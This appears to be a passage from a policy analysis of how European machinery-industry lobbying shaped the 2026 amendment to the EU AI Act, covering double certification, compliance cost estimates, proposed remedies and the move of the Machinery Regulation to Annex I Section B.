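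ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, campaigned alongside the machinery federations in 2026 for an end to "double certification" of the same product. As a description of the 2024 Act, the phrase is misleading. For products in Section A the Act contained four rules meant to prevent exactly that:

- **Article 8(2)** lets manufacturers build the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation into the files and procedures that product law already requires.
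- **Article 9(10)** lets them combine the AI risk-management process with one they already run under another EU law.
- **Article 17(3)** lets them add the Act's quality-management duties to a quality management system that sector law requires.
- **Article 43(3)** makes the AI requirements part of the product's existing conformity assessment. A notified body for that product can check both, provided that it has shown it meets certain of the AI Act's conditions for such bodies.

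The maker of the packaging robot could therefore have prepared one risk assessment with a chapter on the AI, compiled one technical file and gone to one notified body. It could also have signed a single declaration of conformity, because the EU's machinery law provides for one declaration covering all the EU laws that apply to a product.

Industry still found this insufficient, for reasons that vary in strength. The simplest is that combining two files doesn't remove any duties. The robot's maker would have one file but would still have to meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15 and work out alone where an existing document was good enough. This matters mainly because the two laws sometimes use different concepts, as the example of retraining shows.

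Article 17(3) also helps machine builders less than it seems to, because it is written for sectors whose law already requires a quality management system. Medical-device law does, but machinery law requires a system approved by a notified body only if the manufacturer chooses the assessment route based on full quality assurance. A small firm that assesses its own machines may have no formal system to extend, so it would have to build one. But Article 9(10) suits the industry well, because every machine builder already has to assess risks.

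The most practical complaint was that guidance on combining the AI Act with other product laws was incomplete. According to ZVEI (2025), guidance for one of the older product directives, drafted in July 2024, was still unfinished almost a year later, and the first draft would have unintentionally brought many more systems into the high-risk category. For medical devices, a preliminary Commission FAQ covered about 40 questions but left unclear how to reconcile the AI Act's rules on risk management and significant changes with those in medical device law. This shows that permission to combine procedures is of limited use to a company that can't find out how to do it, although the evidence about machinery is indirect because medical devices are more complicated than most machines.

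### What compliance would cost

Industry also expressed the burden in euros. DIGITALEUROPE, the Brussels association of digital technology companies, has used a figure of up to €600,000 for a small firm. By May 2024, German industry was quoting an older figure, an average of €300,000 for a company of 50 employees in the first year it sells an AI product. That figure goes back to a 2021 study by Andrea Renda and colleagues, which the Commission had ordered for its impact assessment.

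The 2021 study's totals depend on assumptions about the firm and the law. The biggest item was a new quality management system, at €193,000 to €330,000. Many machine builders already have such a system and would only need to extend it, so a figure of about €300,000 applies only to those starting from nothing. The study also dates from the year of the Commission's first draft, before lawmakers softened the data requirement and, in 2026, extended simplified quality management from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized firms.

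Both totals are estimates of the cost of complying with the AI Act, including work that no other law requires, such as checking training data, so they don't measure the cost of double regulation. Measuring that would mean counting only the hours that a machine builder already complying with the Machinery Regulation spends proving the same thing again. Neither federation seems to have published such a calculation. The result would probably be much less than €600,000, although the smallest firms might still notice the cost.

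### Which law should give way

Even if the first two claims were entirely true, they would not determine which remedy to choose. VDMA's short paper for the 2026 negotiations compares several remedies, which differ mainly in who decides whether machinery law is good enough.

Its minimum demand was to move the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. How much protection this gives depends on whether somebody writes AI requirements into machinery law. VDMA did not want lawmakers to add wording on changes to the essential health and safety requirements, and pointed to those already in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Moving machinery on those terms would have left the gaps in the table, above all the one on training data, and would have been safe only if the first claim were true.

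VDMA described merging the two sections, with all product laws following the Section B model, as "the most elegant way". The idea had wide support. ZVEI's *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026) counts 48 associations behind it and says they wanted a single assessment with the same level of protection, not weaker safety rules. A merger has one technical advantage over moving machinery alone. A robot with a wireless module may also fall under the Radio Equipment Directive, so if that directive stayed in Section A, the AI Act could still apply to the robot because of the module. The drawback is that the EU would have to write AI rules separately into the other product laws, such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices. Until it did, high-risk AI in those products would have no specific requirements, and afterwards the rules might differ between products.

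The third option was a rule that the more specific law prevails. VDMA modelled it on Article 9 of the Machinery Regulation, under which that regulation does not apply where a more specific EU product law covers the same risk. VDMA proposed adding a matching sentence to Article 8 of the AI Act, so that the Act would not apply to the extent that a more specific product law covers the risks behind Articles 9 to 15. The rule is much shorter than the other solutions and needs no further legislation, but it has two problems.

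One problem is the word "risks" in VDMA's wording, which would let the AI Act's rules fall away if another law addresses the same danger, even if that law contains no comparable duty. Machinery law covers the risk that a robot's arm hits someone, so the AI Act's rules on training data could cease to apply, although machinery law has no rules on training data to replace them. The wording would therefore effectively write the federations' first claim into the Act. The manufacturer would also be the first to judge whether the other law addresses the danger, and an authority might disagree only after the machine was on sale.

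The other problem is deciding which law is more specific, since the Machinery Regulation is more specific about machines and the AI Act about AI. If both laws had a clause of this kind, a manufacturer could argue that each gives way to the other and so neither applies. A court would be very unlikely to accept that, but until a case reached court, companies would have a new uncertainty in place of the old one, about which law applies.

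The Council presidency, which led the talks for the member states, had suggested a more cautious version in which the Commission would switch off parts of the AI Act where sector law had similar AI-specific requirements. VDMA disliked the extra layer of legislation. It also objected to the proposed use of implementing acts, because the Council has little power to stop them, and said that delegated acts would be better. Lawmakers later chose delegated acts for the products that stayed in Section A, but allowed them only where sector law gives equivalent or higher protection, a condition that VDMA's sentence does not mention.

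Guidelines were the mildest remedy proposed. They could explain how to merge two risk assessments, but they can't change a definition or remove a duty, and the delays ZVEI described gave companies little reason to wait for them. VDMA's paper has a heading for the proposal with only an ellipsis under it.

VDMA recommended keeping the original provisions if none of the bigger changes succeeded, because a halfway solution might cause even more confusion. This may have been a negotiating tactic. Taken at face value, it means VDMA considered the double regulation it had opposed for years more tolerable than a complicated attempt to fix it.

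## The calls for delay and simplification, and the law of 2026

Industry also complained that the standards for the AI Act were late. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the maker of a packaging robot expects a harmonised standard to define that level with figures and test methods. Without one, the maker has to guess how accurate its person detector must be, design the robot around that guess, and perhaps redesign it when the standard appears. Notified bodies also have to guess, and they may disagree with each other.

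Lawmakers largely accepted this argument. They wrote in recital 40 of the European Union's 2026 amendment that delays in standards and in appointing national authorities risked raising costs so much that the original dates were no longer justified.

Manufacturers can still comply when harmonised standards are missing, because the standards are voluntary. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises machine builders to carry out their risk assessments anyway, using current technical standards, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The lack of standards was harsher for manufacturers that wanted to avoid outside assessment of products containing high-risk AI, because the 2024 Act gave them that choice only if they applied AI standards or common specifications.

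In March 2022, Orgalim asked lawmakers to delete Article 41, which lets the Commission write common specifications as a fallback. It argued that standardisation should remain market-driven and based on consensus, and that nobody knew which experts would write the Commission's specifications. Companies might also stop contributing to standards that the Commission could replace.

Orgalim's objection to the draft was reasonable, because the draft let the Commission adopt common specifications whenever it considered existing standards insufficient. But deleting Article 41 would have left manufacturers with no official substitute when the standards were late. Lawmakers kept the article with tighter conditions, so Orgalim's request did not cause the later shortage. The Commission was slow to use the power, and recital 40 lists common specifications among the help that was missing.

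### The request to postpone parts of the Machinery Regulation

In September 2025 four European associations made a similar argument about machinery law in *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they were CECE (construction equipment), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden equipment) and FEM (materials handling). Orgalim and VDMA did not sign. The four asked for two postponements:

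- **AI:** The duty to have a notified body assess self-evolving safety systems should start at least 24 months after the Commission had finished interpreting it in its guide to the Machinery Regulation.
- **Cybersecurity:** The rules on protection against corruption and on logging software changes should start on 11 December 2027 instead of 20 January 2027. The later date is when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, takes full effect.

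The cybersecurity request included a fixed date. If it were refused, companies would have to prepare for two laws on the same subject within eleven months, and they expected the relevant machinery standards only in late 2026, just before the first deadline.

The AI request was much more open-ended, because the guide had no completion date. Even if the Commission had finished it that month, outside assessment would have started no earlier than September 2027. The associations did not discuss the request's probable effect on the AI Act. High-risk status depends on outside assessment, so suspending the assessment would have suspended that status for many of the same systems.

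In November 2025 ETUC opposed both postponements. It replied that notified bodies can be accredited for AI without harmonised standards, because accreditors can check the bodies' procedures against the technical state of the art, confirm that staff are competent and ask for demonstrations on test models. This answers the claim that assessment cannot begin, but it doesn't show that two notified bodies would reach the same result.

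ETUC also called the regulation's wording on self-evolving behaviour clear. That is hard to accept, because it is uncertain whether the wording covers a model that stops learning once in use. But ETUC was right that a guide can only explain the law and that tying a deadline to an unfinished guide could delay assessment indefinitely.

On cybersecurity, ETUC argued that companies had known about the requirements for years and that those unwilling to act would not use the extra time. It wrote that if a machine were sold in February 2027 without protection against corruption, users two years later would hardly be able to tell it from a compliant one. Any change in product law creates this problem to some extent. Machines carry their year of construction, but a worker can't tell from the year alone which rules a machine met.

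The associations dropped the AI request from the January 2026 version, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (CEMA, 2026), which the agricultural machinery makers' association CEMA also signed. They gave no reason. IBF Solutions suggests they may have hoped to improve their chances by concentrating on cybersecurity.

The associations also estimated a cost of more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the basic technical design shared by a range of machines. About 90% of the itemised sum is pay for six full-time staff over two years. Postponement would save companies only the part of this work they would otherwise do twice. The associations put the cost of duplication at €5 million for some manufacturers but called 70% of it "generic and unavoidable", so the possible saving is unclear.

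### From refusal to proposal

The best-known call for delay came from company heads rather than the federations. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act's main obligations. The request covered the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but not the Machinery Regulation. VDMA, by contrast, wanted a lasting change in which law governs machines. The Commission refused a pause in July and again in September.

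The Commission had changed its position by 19 November 2025, when it published its Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. For products, the rules would apply 12 months after the Commission confirmed that this support was ready, or on 2 August 2028 at the latest. Machinery would stay in Section A.

The next day, Orgalim's *EU Digital Package Falls Short for EU's Tech Manufacturers* described the changes to the AI Act and the Data Act as "nowhere near the simplification" that manufacturers needed. Orgalim wanted faster action on cybersecurity law and welcomed a planned digital wallet for businesses, but it did not mention machinery law or Section B. Its director general, Ulrich Adam, called for measures that would reduce the burden to be adopted quickly.

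Several governments disliked the flexible start date. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Denmark welcomed a compromise text with fixed deadlines, and Ireland also preferred fixed extensions. A fixed date helps companies plan, but if the standards are late again, the rules will apply before the standards are ready. Denmark therefore wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied.

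### The negotiations of spring 2026

Orgalim and 47 other associations, not including VDMA, signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) of 12 March. The statement called for all sectors with their own product safety laws to move to Section B. It also called for a separate law to delay the AI Act's deadlines quickly, as the EU had done for its sustainability reporting rules. The Commission had proposed that delay in February 2025, and Parliament had approved it on 3 April.

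Lawmakers kept the delay and the other changes in one law, which put them under pressure to agree before 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules for sensitive uses such as hiring were due to apply. Passing the delay separately would have removed that pressure, and perhaps also some of the incentive to compromise on machinery.

In its short paper on the Council presidency's compromise, VDMA complained that the move of machinery to Section B had become burdened with complicated provisions and seemed "increasingly out of reach". It therefore feared losing its main demand when it warned that a halfway solution could be worse than the original text.

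Business owners at Hannover Messe, the industrial trade fair held in April, appealed to the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, to stop new regulation, according to the organiser's article *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026), which cites the magazine WirtschaftsWoche. Merz announced that he wanted to free industrial AI from the "currently too restrictive framework" of EU law. VDMA's Hartmut Rauen said in a statement published by PlasticPortal.eu that Merz's call came "at exactly the right time". Rauen also welcomed an initiative in the European Parliament to avoid double regulation.

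Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, citing Euractiv, reports that overlap with industrial product laws was a main sticking point overnight. The deal moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices and all other Section A products where they were.

The technology association DIGITALEUROPE called the result a "machinery breakthrough" in *AI omnibus* (2026) and said it would save a typical small firm up to €600,000 in duplicate costs. That figure covers all first-year compliance with the AI Act, not just duplicated work. industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial trade unions, called the deal a "dangerous turning point" for workers who operate machinery. VDMA and Orgalim do not seem to have published a prominent reaction. According to Hannover Messe, WirtschaftsWoche reported relief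 in the industry but also asked whether companies had merely lost a convenient excuse.

### How far lobbying explains the result

Both supporters and opponents of the deal credit industry pressure. Hannover Messe presents the relief as the political response to the debate at the fair, though the organiser benefits if the fair seems influential. Ståhl and Romani, writing for ETUC, attribute the change to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. Neither account cites a negotiator or a document that shows how the decision came about.

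The idea predates the fair. Orgalim had signed the request for Section B in March, and Germany had submitted a position paper to the Council in October 2025, before the Commission made its proposal. The fair may still have made the demand a higher political priority.

Medical technology associations also signed the March statement, and the Commission had proposed relief for medical devices in December 2025, but negotiators left those devices in Section A. General industry pressure can't explain why machinery was treated differently. German support for machine builders might explain it, as might the Machinery Regulation itself, which was easier to move because it was new and already contained rules on self-evolving AI.

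Similar wording is also weak evidence of influence. The final law uses the delegated acts that VDMA preferred, but Parliament and Council can block such acts, so lawmakers had their own reason to choose them. The public record shows that VDMA and Orgalim asked for the move and that the chancellor backed relief for industrial AI. How much either federation changed the outcome is unproven.

### What changed for machines

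The European Union's amendment deletes machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I and adds the Machinery Regulation to Section B. For high-risk AI in machines under Article 6(1), only these parts of the Act still apply:

- **Article 6(1)** contains the test for high-risk AI in products.
- **Article 60a** lets member states allow tests of such AI in real conditions.
- **Articles 102 to 112** amend other EU laws and contain the transitional rules and the review of the Act.
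- **Articles 57 to 59**, on supervised test environments known as regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the Act's requirements are part of machinery law.

The exemption does not cover every use of AI in machinery. If a forklift's software also rates its driver's performance, that function can be high-risk under the AI Act's separate list of sensitive uses. The manufacturer would then have to meet the Act's own requirements for that function from 2 December 2027.

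For safety systems, the delegated acts adding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation's Annex III must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards or common specifications, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Products that follow them are presumed to conform to the AI requirements in Annex III.

This interim rule is useful only if the AI Act standards are ready. Even then, as Ståhl and Romani point out, a standard cannot create a protection that the legislation does not guarantee. Until the delegated act applies, Annex III has no requirement on training data for such a standard to satisfy.

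### Two robots, before and after the amendment

For example, a packaging robot might have a self-evolving safety system that stops the arm when a person approaches. The system would be high-risk under both versions of the AI Act. The table shows which rules apply to a model first sold in February 2027 and to one first sold in September 2028.

| Version of the law | First sold in February 2027 | First sold in September 2028 |
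|---|---|---|
| 2024 text | Machinery Regulation from the first sale; AI Act requirements also from 2 August 2027 | Both laws from the first sale |
| 2026 amendment | Machinery Regulation from the first sale; new AI requirements probably for units sold after they take effect | Machinery Regulation, including the new AI requirements if the Commission is on time |

The entry for later units of the February model is uncertain because of the transitional rules. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer of a Section A product, such as a lift, may keep selling an unchanged model without meeting the high-risk requirements if it lawfully sold the first unit before 2 August 2028. But that protection concerns duties under the AI Act, and the robot's new duties will come from machinery law, which normally applies to each machine when it goes on sale.

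Unless the delegated act includes a similar exception, robots sold after it takes effect will need to meet the new requirements, even if the model dates from February 2027. The move to Section B could therefore be less favourable to machine builders than staying in Section A with the same delay.

### Is there a two-year gap?

Ståhl and Romani call the period until August 2028 a "two-year limbo". The phrase accurately describes the uncertainty, since nobody yet knows what the delegated act will require, but it overstates the protection that workers have lost. The AI Act's high-risk rules for products would have started only in August 2027, so the amendment takes away one year of planned protection.

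That lost year results from the postponement rather than the move to Section B. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the Act's requirements would still have started on 2 August 2028, as they will for lifts and toys. During the lost year, a notified body must still assess the February robot's learning system and the manufacturer must keep records of the system's safety decisions, but there are no rules on the quality of its training data.

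The larger risk begins after August 2028. If the Commission misses its deadline, the September robot will have to meet only the existing machinery rules, because the amendment does not appear to restore the AI Act's requirements. A lift with comparable AI would by then have to comply with the Act. So the unions have good reason to press for an early delegated act, even though their two-year figure is too high.

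Machine builders have a similar interest, because the amendment sets no minimum period between the delegated act's adoption and its application, and a late text could leave them little time to prepare. No draft seems to have been public by early December 2026. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, noted in August in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect would depend on the precise content of the future act.

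### The January 2027 deadline

The amendment did not move the Machinery Regulation's start date or postpone its cybersecurity rules. The testing company TÜV NORD explains in *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period in which manufacturers could choose between it and the old directive. In mid-November 2026, Ciupek (2026) still told engineers in *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet* that, from 2027, connected machines must be secure when they leave the factory.

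Manufacturers also sought more time to comply with Omnibus IV, a separate simplification proposal that would make digital declarations of conformity mandatory. FEM's *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV* complains that other product sectors would get 24 months to adapt, while machine builders would have to comply in January 2027. The Machinery Regulation as adopted lets manufacturers choose between paper and digital declarations, and Omnibus IV would remove that choice.
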